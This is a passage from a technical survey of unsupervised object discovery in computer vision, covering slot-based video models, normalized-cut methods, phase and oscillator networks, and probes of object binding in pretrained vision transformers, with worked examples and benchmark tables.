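Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2023), in *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities*, removed both requirements. Their system, VideoSAUR, uses a frozen self-supervised encoder to compute features for every patch in the current frame and in a later one. It then calculates the cosine similarity A_ij between each current patch *i* and each later patch *j*, which is 1 if the two feature vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It sets the probability of negative similarities to zero and applies a softmax to the rest:

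P_ij = exp(A_ij / τ) / Σ_n exp(A_in / τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best match. Suppose a patch on a mug has a similarity of 0.9 with the place the mug has moved to, 0.8 with a neighbouring patch on the mug and 0.1 with the table. With τ = 0.075, the value that worked best, the probabilities are 0.79, 0.21 and 0.00.

The decoder has to predict these probabilities from the current slots, before the movement happens. This is easiest if patches that move together share a slot. The target remains useful when nothing moves, because it still reflects which patches resemble one another.

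Zadaianchuk and colleagues compared this target with ordinary feature reconstruction on MOVi-C and on YouTube-VIS, a collection of varied real videos. They measured foreground ARI over whole clips, so a model loses points if an object changes slots.

| Training target | MOVi-C | YouTube-VIS |
|---|---|---|
| Current features | 40.2 | 35.4 |
| Feature shifts | 60.8 | 26.2 |
| Both | 60.7 | 39.5 |

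Feature shifts were enough on the synthetic clips, but on real videos they helped only when combined with reconstruction. The score of 39.5 on YouTube-VIS was still a large advance over SAVi without hints, which scored 11.1, and over cutting every frame into the same fixed blocks, which scored about 24.

VideoSAUR also performed better than SAVi when the camera moved, which creates optical flow even in the background. From MOVi-D to MOVi-E, which adds camera movement, the score of a SAVi model trained on optical flow fell from 19.4 to 2.7, while the score of VideoSAUR trained only on feature shifts rose from 55.7 to 62.5.

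### Asking what would move

Most objects in a room are at rest at any moment, although many could move. *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an object by its possible motions. Two pieces of matter belong to the same Spelke object if, whatever action moves one, the other hardly moves relative to it.

Their network, EISEN, learns to apply this definition to still images, using flow from real or simulated videos as its training signal. It judges whether pairs of points belong to the same object. In training, two points count as parts of different objects if only one moves, and as parts of one object if both belong to the same moving region. If neither moves, the pair provides no evidence, and the training loss ignores it. A network trained to label single pixels as moving object or background does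 not ignore motionless pixels, so it learns that a resting cup is background.

In simulated rooms where an invisible force pushed the objects, EISEN reached a mean IoU of 0.638 on new scenes after learning from motion alone. Mask R-CNN, trained on the same motion, reached 0.467. EISEN trained on complete masks reached 0.675, so in this setting learning from motion was nearly as accurate as learning from complete masks.

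Real objects usually move because something else moves them. When a robot arm lifts a lid, the arm and the lid form one moving region. But the arm also moves when it holds nothing, so EISEN learns to recognise it first. In the next round of training, EISEN assigns the arm's pixels to the arm and treats the rest of the moving region as a separate object. On videos of robot arms handling household items, the mean IoU rose from 0.336 after the first round to 0.453 after the second and 0.551 after the third.

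This method still depends on the motion in the videos. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) notes that such motion is hard to interpret when the camera moves, several things move at once, or the parts of a flexible body move by different amounts. It proposes using a video-predicting network to infer what could move instead. The method copies a patch of an object to a new position, and the network fills in the rest of the frame. However, pushing a person's hand might move only the hand or the whole person, and the network makes a single prediction that blurs the two.

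Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, used a network that can generate several outcomes. Their SpelkeNet has 7 billion parameters and learned mainly from about 7,000 hours of internet video. It is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene may change. It finds an object in a still picture as follows:

1. The model estimates how likely each place is to move if the camera stays still.
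2. The system picks a likely place and adds a virtual poke, a flow arrow that forces this place to move.
3. The model fills in the flow for the rest of the picture.
4. The system repeats this with different pokes and random choices. In the tests it used eight directions, with three completions each.
5. It scores every place by how well its motion agrees with the pokes and keeps the places above a threshold.

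If f_r is the *r*-th of R pokes and d_r(u) is the average predicted motion at place *u*, then

score(u) = (1/R) Σ_r f_r · d_r(u).

Suppose we poke a mug one unit to the right and then one unit to the left, and it moves 0.9 units in the direction of the poke each time. Its score is (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9. If the model also moves a nearby book 0.3 units to the right both times, the book's score is (0.3 − 0.3)/2 = 0. Varying the direction of the poke thus removes unrelated motion from the score.

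The team tested SpelkeNet on SpelkeBench, a set of 500 images annotated with movable objects. Given a point on each object, SpelkeNet reached a mean IoU of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for SAM2, a segmentation model trained on labelled masks, and 0.48 for the earlier patch-copying method. SAM2 often outlined printed designs or parts that cannot move separately. The benchmark somewhat favours SpelkeNet because the team removed immovable things from the annotations. Without the points, SAM2 had a higher mean IoU than SpelkeNet (0.68 against 0.57) but also produced many more masks that matched no object.

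SpelkeNet's masks were useful for editing pictures, a task that the benchmark's definition does not directly influence. When the same editing program moved objects using these masks instead of SAM's, the overlap between the edited object and its correct position rose from 0.63 to 0.78.

### Where common motion misleads

Motion provides no direct evidence about the boundaries of things that never move. Chen and colleagues mention houses and street signs as objects EISEN may miss, and Venkatesh and colleagues excluded kitchen sinks and traffic signs from SpelkeBench. Omitting such objects hardly matters for a robot that only picks things up, but a driver needs to recognise traffic signs.

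Things can also move together without being one object. When Venkatesh and colleagues poked the bottom item in a stack, the resulting mask included everything resting on it. Under Chen and colleagues' definition these are separate objects, since someone could lift the top one off, but a poke at the bottom tests only one possible action. The mask is still right for carrying the stack. SpelkeNet's fully automatic version combines pokes at many places, so it may detect that the items can also move separately.

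Like image models, video models can also make the opposite error and split one object between slots. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) addresses this problem, and an earlier system, SOLV, merges such slots after they form.

### Keeping a slot on the same object

A network playing cups and balls could outline all three cups perfectly in every frame and still lose track of the ball. If slot 1 holds the cup with the ball in one frame and an empty cup in the next, the network attaches anything it has stored about the ball to the wrong cup.

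In *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared SlotContrast, a slot model that links frames, with a model that finds the objects anew in each frame. On individual frames of YouTube-VIS, the two had almost the same adjusted Rand index (ARI), 41.9 and 41.7. Over whole videos, SlotContrast scored 32.1, while the other model scored 12.1 because its objects kept changing slots.

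The link between frames can be very simple. When Li and colleagues removed SlotContrast's learned predictor and started each frame from the previous slots unchanged, its score rose slightly, to 33.0. Their own system has no learned link. It finds the objects separately in each frame, then pairs new slots with old ones to maximize total similarity. They report a gain of 15.7 ARI points on MOVi-D and competitive results on YouTube-VIS.

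Tracking objects by their features works as long as the features distinguish them. Identical cups differ only in position, and they can swap positions. A tracker can still follow them by looking for each cup near where it was a moment ago, but this fails when one cup disappears behind another. In tests by Kipf and colleagues, SAVi kept track of an object hidden by a similar-looking one in one clip but swapped two objects in a more crowded clip. Researchers call this error slot swapping.

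Errors of this kind accumulate. VideoSAUR's foreground ARI on YouTube-VIS was 39.5 over clips of six frames, but Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, measured 28.9 over full videos of up to 76 frames. Their system, SlotContrast, adds a loss that rewards a slot for staying similar to itself and different from all others. For slot *i* at time *t*, the loss is

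ℓ_i = −log [ exp(sim(s_i,t−1, s_i,t)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(s_i,t−1, s_k,t)/τ) ],

where sim is cosine similarity and the sum covers every other slot in the batch, including those from other videos. Suppose there are three slots and τ is 0.5. If slot 1 has a similarity of 0.9 with its own next state and 0.3 and 0.1 with the others, its loss is −0.69. If it swaps objects with slot 2, so that the 0.9 and the 0.3 change places, the loss rises to 1.38.

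SlotContrast learns a fixed starting vector for each slot, so the slots within one video could stay different just by retaining information from their starting vectors. Comparing them with slots from other videos in the batch prevents this shortcut, because each slot has the same starting vector in every video and can differ between videos only through what it encodes from each one.

Over full YouTube-VIS videos, SlotContrast scored 38.0 in foreground ARI and 33.7 in mean best overlap, compared with 31.2 and 29.7 for VideoSAUR with a newer encoder. On MOVi-E, SlotContrast also had higher foreground ARI (82.9 versus 77.1), but its overlap was lower (29.2 versus 34.4). Its slots followed the objects in MOVi-E more reliably, but their masks fitted less well.

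### Separating appearance from identity

One possible reason for this trade-off is that the two losses conflict when applied to the same vector. When a cup passes from light into shade, its slot has to change so that the decoder can reconstruct the new features, but the contrastive loss rewards the slot for staying the same. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dual-State Slot Attention* that this conflict contributes to slot swapping, and they give each slot two vectors.

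The local state describes the object's appearance in the current frame, and the decoder reconstructs the frame's features from it. The identity state carries information from frame to frame, and a small recurrent network updates it from the local state. The contrastive loss applies only to the identity state, and the system stops the identity losses from altering the local state. In the next frame, each slot searches for its object using the identity state plus an estimate of the object's new appearance and position.

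Tran and colleagues also changed a step of Slot Attention that lets a hidden object's slot take in the content of a visible object. Suppose the visible object's slot has a 0.95 share of the attention in each of four patches, and the hidden object's slot has the remaining 0.05. Slot Attention divides each share by the slot's total, so both slots end up with weights of 0.25 and take in the same content at full strength. The new version multiplies each weight by the square root of the original share, which reduces the visible object's slot to 97 percent strength and the hidden object's slot to 22 percent.

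They tested the two changes separately on MOVi-C, with all scores computed over whole videos.

| Version | ARI | Foreground ARI | Mean best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 53.3 | 65.5 | 24.7 |
| Two states | 57.7 | 70.2 | 26.1 |
| Weaker updates for hidden objects | 71.2 | 57.6 | 26.7 |
| Both changes | 68.6 | 67.6 | 28.9 |

Most of the improvement in ARI came from the weaker updates, but on their own they reduced foreground accuracy. The two states prevented that loss. Keeping the training signals separate also helped, since ARI fell from 68.6 to 56.9 when the identity losses could alter the local state.

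On YouTube-VIS, the full system reached a foreground ARI of 70.1. SlotContrast scored 49.4 under the same conditions, and the best earlier system, which preheats its slots, scored 63.0. On MOVi-C, the preheating system had higher foreground ARI and overlap than the full system, but a much lower ARI over the whole image.

Tran and colleagues also selected 53 MOVi-C clips in which an object disappears completely and then returns. Their model's ARI was 71.3, compared with 47.4 for SlotContrast and 69.1 for RandSF.Q, another recent system. The lead over RandSF.Q is small for so few clips. The clips show scanned household objects, most of which look different from one another, so a model can often recognise a returning object by its appearance. If the objects were identical cups, the model would have to infer a hidden cup's path from the motion before and after the occlusion. Tran and colleagues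 say that long occlusions remain an open problem and that their frozen encoder may not distinguish similar-looking objects well enough.

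## Grouping by affinity and by phase

A slot model stores each object in a slot, and many of its errors involve having too many slots, too few, or two that swap contents. Other methods need no slots because they treat belonging to the same object as a relation between places in the image. One family calculates an affinity for every pair of pixels or patches, which measures how strongly the two belong together, and divides the image where affinities are weak. The other assigns each feature an angle, called its phase, and groups features with similar phases.

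### Cutting a graph

*Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* (Shi and Malik, 1997) treats an image as a graph. Every pixel is a node, and the edge between nodes *i* and *j* has a weight w_ij, called their affinity. Dividing the nodes into groups A and B removes all the edges between the two groups, and the cut is the total weight of those edges.

The smallest cut is often a bad one. Take four patches that show the two halves of an apple, the body of a pear and the pear's stalk, with these affinities:

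| | Apple, left | Apple, right | Pear, body | Pear, stalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, left | – | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Apple, right | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pear, body | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.3 |
| Pear, stalk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |

The stalk does not look much like anything else. Cutting it off removes only 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5, while separating the apple from the whole pear removes 0.6. The smallest cut therefore leaves the apple and the body of the pear in one group.

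Shi and Malik's remedy is to compare the cut with each group's total connection to the graph:

Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B) / assoc(A, V) + cut(A, B) / assoc(B, V).

V is the set of all nodes, and assoc(A, V) is the sum of the affinities between each node in A and every other node. This sum is 2.2 for the apple and 1.2 for the pear, so separating them has a normalised cut of 0.6/2.2 + 0.6/1.2 = 0.77. Cutting off the stalk gives 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/2.9 = 1.17. The stalk's term is 1, the highest possible value, because the stalk loses all its connections.

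There are only seven ways to divide four patches, but the number roughly doubles with each extra patch. Shi and Malik therefore let each node take any real value instead of one of two labels. The problem then becomes a standard equation of linear algebra,

(D − W) y = λ D y,

where W is the affinity table and D is a diagonal matrix of each node's total affinity. The solution with λ = 0 gives every node the same value, so it divides nothing. The solution with the next smallest λ approximates the best cut. For the fruit it is (1, 1, −1.56, −2.22), and the signs separate the apple from the pear.

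To find more groups, the algorithm cuts each part again and stops when the normalised cut rises above a chosen limit. That limit determines the number of groups. Shi and Malik used 0.04 for a photograph of a baseball game and 0.08 for a weather radar image.

### Replacing brightness with learned features

Shi and Malik calculated the affinity between pixels from brightness, colour or texture, and reduced it with distance. If brightness is the cue, the lit and shaded sides of a mug have a low affinity. In their picture of a zebra, patches of coat with stripes running in different directions counted as different textures. Shi and Malik did not expect these cues to produce a final segmentation, and proposed that knowledge about objects should confirm or revise the groups.

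Self-supervised encoders later supplied some of that knowledge. LOST, the method in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (2021), compares the DINO features of all patches and connects those that correlate positively. It assumes that an object covers less area than the background, so the object's patches should have fewer connections. LOST picks the patch with the fewest connections as a seed, adds other sparsely connected patches that correlate with the seed, and draws a box around the region that resembles this set.

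*Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) applied Shi and Malik's equation to the same kind of features. Its system, TokenCut, sets the affinity of two patches to 1 if the cosine similarity of their features is at least 0.2, and to 0.00001 otherwise. It solves the equation, splits the patches at the mean value, and takes the side with the most extreme value as the object. On PASCAL VOC 2012, TokenCut's box had an IoU above 0.5 with a true box in 72.1 percent of the images. The figure was 64.0 percent for LOST and 31.6 percent for Edge Boxes, an older method that proposes boxes from the edges in an image. The cutting algorithm was 25 years old, so most of the progress came from the affinities.

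A newer encoder does not necessarily give better affinities. DINOv2's feature maps contain artefacts that make LOST less accurate, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that LOST improves when an extra token, added without retraining, cleans up the maps.

### Cuts as training labels

TokenCut finds only one object per picture. Wang, Girdhar and colleagues (2023), in *Cut and Learn for Unsupervised Object Detection and Instance Segmentation*, extended it to several objects and then used the results to train a detector. Their system, CutLER, works as follows:

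1. A normalised cut on DINO features separates one object from the rest of the picture.
2. The system blanks out that object's patches in the affinity table and cuts again, for up to three masks per picture.
3. An ordinary detection network trains on these masks as if people had drawn them, using the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet.
4. The detector's confident predictions become additional labels, and it trains on them for three more rounds.

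The cuts miss many objects, and a normal training loss would penalise the detector for finding them, so CutLER's loss ignores any predicted region that overlaps none of the masks. The team added the components one at a time and measured average precision on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| System | Average precision |
|---|---|
| TokenCut's masks, used directly | 4.9 |
| Detector trained on TokenCut's masks | 13.5 |
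| With up to three masks per picture | 15.8 |
| With the more lenient loss | 16.6 |
| With objects pasted into other pictures | 17.7 |
| With self-training | 18.9 |

The biggest gain came from training a detector. This is probably because the errors in the cuts vary from picture to picture, while the way objects look against their backgrounds recurs, so the detector mostly learns how objects look. FreeSOLO, the best earlier system, scored 9.4 even though it had also trained on COCO's images.

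Several later systems keep this approach and improve the masks. *CutS3D* (2024) adds depth information and cuts along an object's boundaries in three dimensions, and *S2D* (2025) uses CutS3D's masks as its starting point for video. *Ensemble Foreground Management for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2025) improved CutLER on most measures by correcting its training masks. It also reports that CutLER's cuts would have taken three weeks for all of ImageNet with 18 processes in parallel.

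COLER, the system in *Enhancing Object Discovery for Unsupervised Instance Segmentation and Object Detection* (2025), had higher precision on COCO than earlier methods at the 0.5 threshold, but lower precision when the average included stricter thresholds. It apparently finds more objects but outlines them less exactly. On LVIS, which labels many more kinds of object in COCO's photographs, it was best on every measure. On YouTube-VIS, a video dataset, *VVitCutLER* (2026) raised CutLER's mask precision from 29.0 to 32.5.

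### Touching objects and the number of cuts

If a second apple that touches the first replaces the pear, every pair of patches has an affinity of 0.8. Cutting off one patch gives a normalised cut of 2.4/2.4 + 2.4/7.2 = 1.33. Separating the two apples gives 3.2/4.8 + 3.2/4.8, which is also 1.33. The other five possible cuts give the same value, so the affinities contain no information about where the boundary between the apples lies.

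If the apples lie apart, TokenCut can still isolate one because it keeps only the largest connected region, but touching apples form a single region. Depth helps when one apple is in front of the other, but CutS3D still has difficulty separating neighbouring objects of the same kind when there is no visible boundary in depth. VideoCutLER can merge objects that are very close together or look alike, even though it uses several frames. Slot models that reconstruct features also have trouble separating two identical mugs, which suggests the problem comes more from the features than from the grouping method.

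The number of cuts plays the same role as the number of slots. Shi and Malik set it indirectly, by limiting the value of the normalised cut, while CutLER allows at most three masks per picture. Without self-training, CutLER's precision was 16.9 with two masks per picture and 17.7 with three or four. A photograph of ten people yields at most three training masks, so finding the other people depends on the detector.

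In principle, a single calculation could supply all the objects, since the equation has further solutions with larger values of λ. Shi and Malik warned that these solutions become unreliable because approximation errors accumulate. Wang, Girdhar and colleagues confirmed this on COCO, where taking three masks from three solutions lowered TokenCut's precision from 4.9 to 3.6. Making three successive cuts instead kept precision at 4.9 and found just as many additional objects.

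### Firing together or firing faster

Grouping by phase comes from the hypothesis that the brain binds features by synchronised firing. Charles Legéndy, Peter Milner and Christoph von der Malsburg proposed it independently, according to *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*. The neurons for "red" and "apple" might fire together, then those for "green" and "pear". The same neurons could represent a green apple and a red pear by firing in different pairs.

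In the 1980s, researchers found a pattern of this kind in the visual cortex of awake kittens. Neurons that responded to one continuous contour synchronised to within milliseconds, even when they were up to 7 millimetres apart. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* argues that timing suits grouping better than firing rate does. If the neurons for two objects all fire faster, a receiving cell cannot separate them by object, but a cell sensitive to coincidences can distinguish two groups that fire at different moments.

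The neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema defends the opposite view in *Solving the binding problem* (2023), which *GASPnet* (2025) cites alongside the work on synchrony. He argues that neurons form an assembly by raising their firing rates, and don't need to oscillate or synchronise. On this account, the neurons for "red" and "apple" are grouped at a given moment because both are more active than the rest. A higher rate is a single mark, so it can pick out only one object at a time, and the brain can bind the pear's features only after the apple's neurons have become less active. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether the brain binds several objects at once or one after another.

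Finding synchrony in the cortex does not establish that later cells use it, and *Phase synchrony facilitates binding and segmentation of natural images* calls synchrony's role as a code for binding hotly debated. An artificial network can use phases for binding whether or not the brain uses synchrony that way.

### Features with a direction

In 2022, Sindy Löwe and colleagues introduced the Complex AutoEncoder, which uses the angles of complex numbers to mark objects. The network could separate up to three simple shapes in greyscale images. *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2023) replaced the complex number with a vector of *n* numbers. The vector's length gives the strength of a feature, and its direction shows which object the feature belongs to.

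The image enters with all its features pointing the same way. Each layer applies the same weights to all *n* components and adds a learned offset, which can turn the result. Call this result ψ. The layer also applies its weights to the lengths of the inputs alone, ignoring their directions, which gives a number χ. It then sets the strength of the output to the average,

m = ½ ‖ψ‖ + ½ χ,

before a normalisation step and a cut-off at zero. With weights of 1 and no offset, take three inputs of length 1, two pointing one way and the third pointing the opposite way. Their vector sum has length 1 and their lengths add up to 3, so m = 2. The two aligned inputs would produce exactly the same value by themselves, which means the layer has ignored the third. Features that point the same way thus act together, while opposed ones drop out.

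The network learns by rebuilding the image from the lengths, so the training loss has no term for the directions. The directions come to match objects because the parts of an object help to predict one another, and the network can fully combine information about those parts only if their directions are aligned. When Löwe and colleagues used ‖ψ‖ alone instead of the average, foreground ARI on images of four shapes fell from 98.7 to 5.9.

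To read out masks, the system scales the output vectors to length 1, ignores very weak ones and clusters the rest by direction. K-means must be given the number of objects, but a method that merges clusters until they are a set distance apart does not need it. Löwe and colleagues trained Rotating Features and Slot Attention on images of six shapes, then tested them on images of two to ten shapes without specifying the number. Rotating Features with the merging method stayed fairly accurate, while Slot Attention became much worse as the number of shapes grew. When both systems were given the number, Slot Attention did better.

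### How many objects stay separate

The number of dimensions limits how many objects can have well-separated directions. In *n* dimensions, the *n* axes and their opposites give 2*n* directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart. A complex number has two dimensions, so it has room for only four such directions, while ten dimensions have room for twenty. On greyscale images of four shapes, *OrthoRF* (Touska, Fagginger Auer and colleagues, 2026) reports a foreground ARI of 66.7 with two dimensions, 93.7 with three and 99.1 with six. With ten dimensions, Löwe and colleagues separated ten shapes with a score of 95.9, although they made this easy by giving each shape its own colour and depth.

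These scores come from the network's output, where each pixel has its own vectors. A later reasoning stage would be more likely to use the compressed code in the middle of the autoencoder, where Löwe and colleagues could separate only two objects. They trained a classifier on this code and matched the direction of each predicted class to the pixels. With a digit and one shape in the image, the labelled masks had an IoU of 78.5, compared with 39.3 for labels assigned at random. With a digit and two shapes, the IoU was 23.0, slightly below the random baseline of 26.5.

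OrthoRF gives each object its own axis. A softmax makes the components of each vector compete, and a second loss pushes them to carry unrelated information. A threshold then gives the masks without clustering. Since a pixel can pass the threshold on two axes, the masks can include hidden parts of an object. With five dimensions, their overlap with the complete shapes was 98, compared with about 80 for Rotating Features, whose clustering allows only one object per pixel.

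The drawback is that the axes behave much like slots. With three dimensions for four shapes, OrthoRF scored 65.3 in foreground ARI, well below Rotating Features' 93.7. But with 20 dimensions, OrthoRF scored 99.7 and Rotating Features fell to 71.3.

Colour makes grouping harder. *CORE* (Touska and Cerfontaine, 2026) reports that Rotating Features' score on coloured versions of the four shapes fell from 98.2 with one shared colour to 49.4 when each shape could have any of five. The network tended to group different shapes of the same colour. Adding depth to the input largely solved this. CORE solves it without depth, scoring 99.1 with five colours. It replaces the learned offset, which can change a vector's length and direction, with a learned rotation, which changes only the direction.

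The rotation may not account for most of CORE's improvement, because CORE also has a different decoder. On Tetrominoes, the collection of flat blocks, making the same decoder changes to Rotating Features raised its foreground ARI from 12.7 to 92.3, compared with 97.7 for CORE.

### Coupled oscillators

In the networks above, phases align only as a side effect of reconstruction. The Kuramoto model, a standard description of how oscillators fall into step, makes them influence one another directly. Each phase θ_i changes at the rate

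ω_i + Σ_j J_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i),

where ω_i is the oscillator's own speed and J_ij is the strength of its connection to oscillator *j*. A positive connection pulls two phases together, and a negative one pushes them apart. Segmentation needs both kinds of effect. *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) notes that standard coupled oscillators often all settle on one phase, or let a larger object suppress a smaller one.

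Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built an image network called AKOrN from such units. Each unit is a vector x_i of length 1, and one step of the update is

Δx_i = Ω_i x_i + Proj(c_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j),

x_i ← (x_i + γ Δx_i) / ‖x_i + γ Δx_i‖.

The matrix Ω_i turns the unit at its own speed, c_i is the input from the image, and γ is the step size. Proj removes the part of the pull that points along x_i, leaving the part that turns it. The division restores the vector's length to 1.

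Suppose two units start at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with no input and no rotation of their own, and γ is 0.5. If both connections are 1, the units become (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89) after one step, and the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 37 degrees. If both connections are −1, the angle grows to 143 degrees.

In AKOrN, the inputs c come from features of the image patches, and the units start in random directions. The connections come from a learned attention layer, so they change with the state of the units. After several steps, the network forms weighted sums of the units and keeps only the lengths of these sums, which stay the same if all the units rotate together. These lengths determine the input to the next block.

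AKOrN learns to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures, without reconstructing anything. Miyato and colleagues obtain masks by clustering the features from the last block, so the masks depend on the phases only indirectly.

On ClevrTex, AKOrN had a foreground ARI of 88.5. Slot Attention scored 62.4, and the best slot model in the comparison scored 92.9. AKOrN trailed that model by more on the camouflaged version, scoring 77.0 against 86.2. The table compares AKOrN with the other phase models, using foreground ARI for Tetrominoes and mean best overlap for PASCAL VOC.

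| Model | Mark of membership | Tetrominoes | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex AutoEncoder | Angle | 0.0 | 32.9 |
| Rotating Features | Direction | 42.0 | 40.7 |
| CORE | Direction, changed by rotation | 97.6 | 40.8 |
| AKOrN | Coupled oscillators | 93.1 | 52.0 |

On PASCAL VOC, the first three models used features from a pretrained DINO encoder, while AKOrN learned its own from ImageNet. Without DINO, Rotating Features scored 28.2, barely above the 24.7 for dividing every picture into the same rectangles. AKOrN loses its lead on some simple scenes, such as images with two to four shapes, where its foreground ARI was 71.3, compared with 74.4 for Rotating Features and 83.3 for OrthoRF.

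Every oscillator has length 1, so it cannot indicate that a feature is absent. Miyato and colleagues therefore expect AKOrN to do poorly on tasks that require remembering whether something occurred. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (Fanaskov and Oseledets, 2025) proposes a theory that couples oscillators to ordinary units. The ordinary units would represent the strength of a feature, while the oscillators would exchange information.

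On COCO, AKOrN's mean best overlap was 31.3, close to DINOSAUR's 31.6 but below SPOT's score. Miyato and colleagues also clustered the features of ordinary self-supervised encoders, which have no oscillators. The best of these scored 47.3 on PASCAL VOC and 29.4 on COCO, within five points of AKOrN on both. Much of the grouping therefore does not depend on oscillators.

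## Object grouping in pretrained vision transformers

Ordinary self-supervised encoders group patches fairly well, although they are trained without labels for which patches belong together. Slot models and graph cuts both use whatever grouping the features contain, but their scores also depend on how well they extract it. A more direct test is whether one can tell from an encoder's internal vectors if any two patches lie on the same object.

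### Probing pairs of patches

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from the internal activity of a trained network, whose weights stay frozen. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activity contains information about that property. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one might learn to compute the property on its own.

A probe for whether two patches belong to the same object has to take both patches as input, because "same object" is a relation between them. Labels for single patches can't capture this relation, since two different apples share the label "apple" and the numbering in labels like "object 1" is arbitrary.

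A probe that tests whether two patches belong to the same object has to multiply their features instead of adding them. Suppose one feature is +1 on every patch of the left apple and −1 on every patch of the right apple. The sum is 2 for two patches of the left apple, −2 for two patches of the right apple, and 0 for one patch of each. A linear probe can only put a threshold on this sum, so it cannot accept both 2 and −2 while rejecting 0. The product is 1 for both same-apple pairs and −1 for the mixed pair, so a single threshold can separate them.

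In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) call the relation IsSameObject. Their quadratic probe estimates its probability as

P(same) = σ(xᵀWy + b),

where x and y are the vectors of the two patches, W is a learned symmetric table of weights, b is a learned number, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Attention also compares patches by multiplying their features, which is why the team expected transformers to store the relation in this form.

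### Accuracy under different training methods

Li and colleagues trained their probes on ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects and many of their parts. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time. On DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe reached 90.2 percent accuracy at a layer about three quarters of the way through the network.

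From the middle layers onwards, the full quadratic probe did better than the linear probe and better than two probes that first label each patch and then check whether the two patches' labels match. One of these labels patches by class and the other by object number. The encoder therefore holds more than class labels. A quadratic probe that could only multiply each feature by the same feature of the other patch also did worse than the full one, so the information is not confined to a few dedicated features.

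The team also tested three other large transformers. One was trained on labeled ImageNet photographs to classify them. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions. The third, a masked autoencoder (MAE), was trained to reconstruct the missing patches of an image from the fraction it was given. The last column gives the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes.

| Encoder | Accuracy (%) | Errors removed (%) |
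|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 64 |
| Supervised | 84.2 | 42 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 38 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 14 |

MAE scores even lower than the 77.2 percent achieved by a rule with a single learned threshold on the distance between two patches' vectors. Since all four networks are transformers, Li and colleagues conclude that grouping comes from the training objective, not the architecture. DINO is trained to give consistent outputs for different views of the same picture, which rewards features that stay with an object across views. Class labels and captions name objects, so training on them could make the vectors of an object's patches more similar. This explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues did not test it by changing one objective at a time.

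### Four identical cars

To see where the signal arises, the team made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it increasingly picked out the individual car, and in the later layers it grouped all the red cars together.

Li and colleagues prove that only position can distinguish two identical patches in a transformer, because without it every step would treat them alike. Probes for a patch's coordinates became noticeably less accurate near the end of the network, which is consistent with the cars merging late.

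With four identical cars, the team subtracted one car's patch vectors from those of the matching patches on each of the other cars. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other cars, along three directions. The team takes this as evidence that a low-dimensional subspace marks object identity. But matching patches on a given pair of cars are always the same distance apart in the image, so a code for position alone could produce similar clusters.

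They then disturbed the signal at layer 18 by using the probe's weights to extract a "binding" component from every patch vector and shuffling these components among the patches of an image. With a retrained output layer, mean IoU for instance segmentation fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and DINO's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead used the true masks to give all patches of an object the same average component, the IoU rose to 37.0.

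The shuffle probably damaged more than grouping, because performance on semantic segmentation, which does not require telling objects of the same class apart, also fell from 44.1 to 39.2. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a clean split between features and binding is a simplifying assumption, and that they have not shown a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

### A signal that fades with distance

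Two patches chosen at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without ever linking the far ends of a large object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then measured how their answers for same-object pairs depend on distance. The average probability follows the curve

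P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance in patches, λ is the range over which the signal fades, and c is a floor that remains at any distance. For DINOv3 on COCO, λ is about 5.5 and c about 0.43. The part above the floor therefore shrinks to 37 percent of its size with every 5.5 patches.

Large objects contain more distant pairs, so Singal also compared objects of similar size. These are the probabilities for DINOv3 on ADE20K.

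| Object size in patches | 0–3 apart | 3–6 | 6–10 | 10–15 | 15–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 64 or more | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The rows are nearly identical, so distance matters much more than size. When distance is not held fixed, accuracy on same-object pairs falls from 97.5 percent for objects of two to four patches to 61.6 percent for objects of 64 or more.

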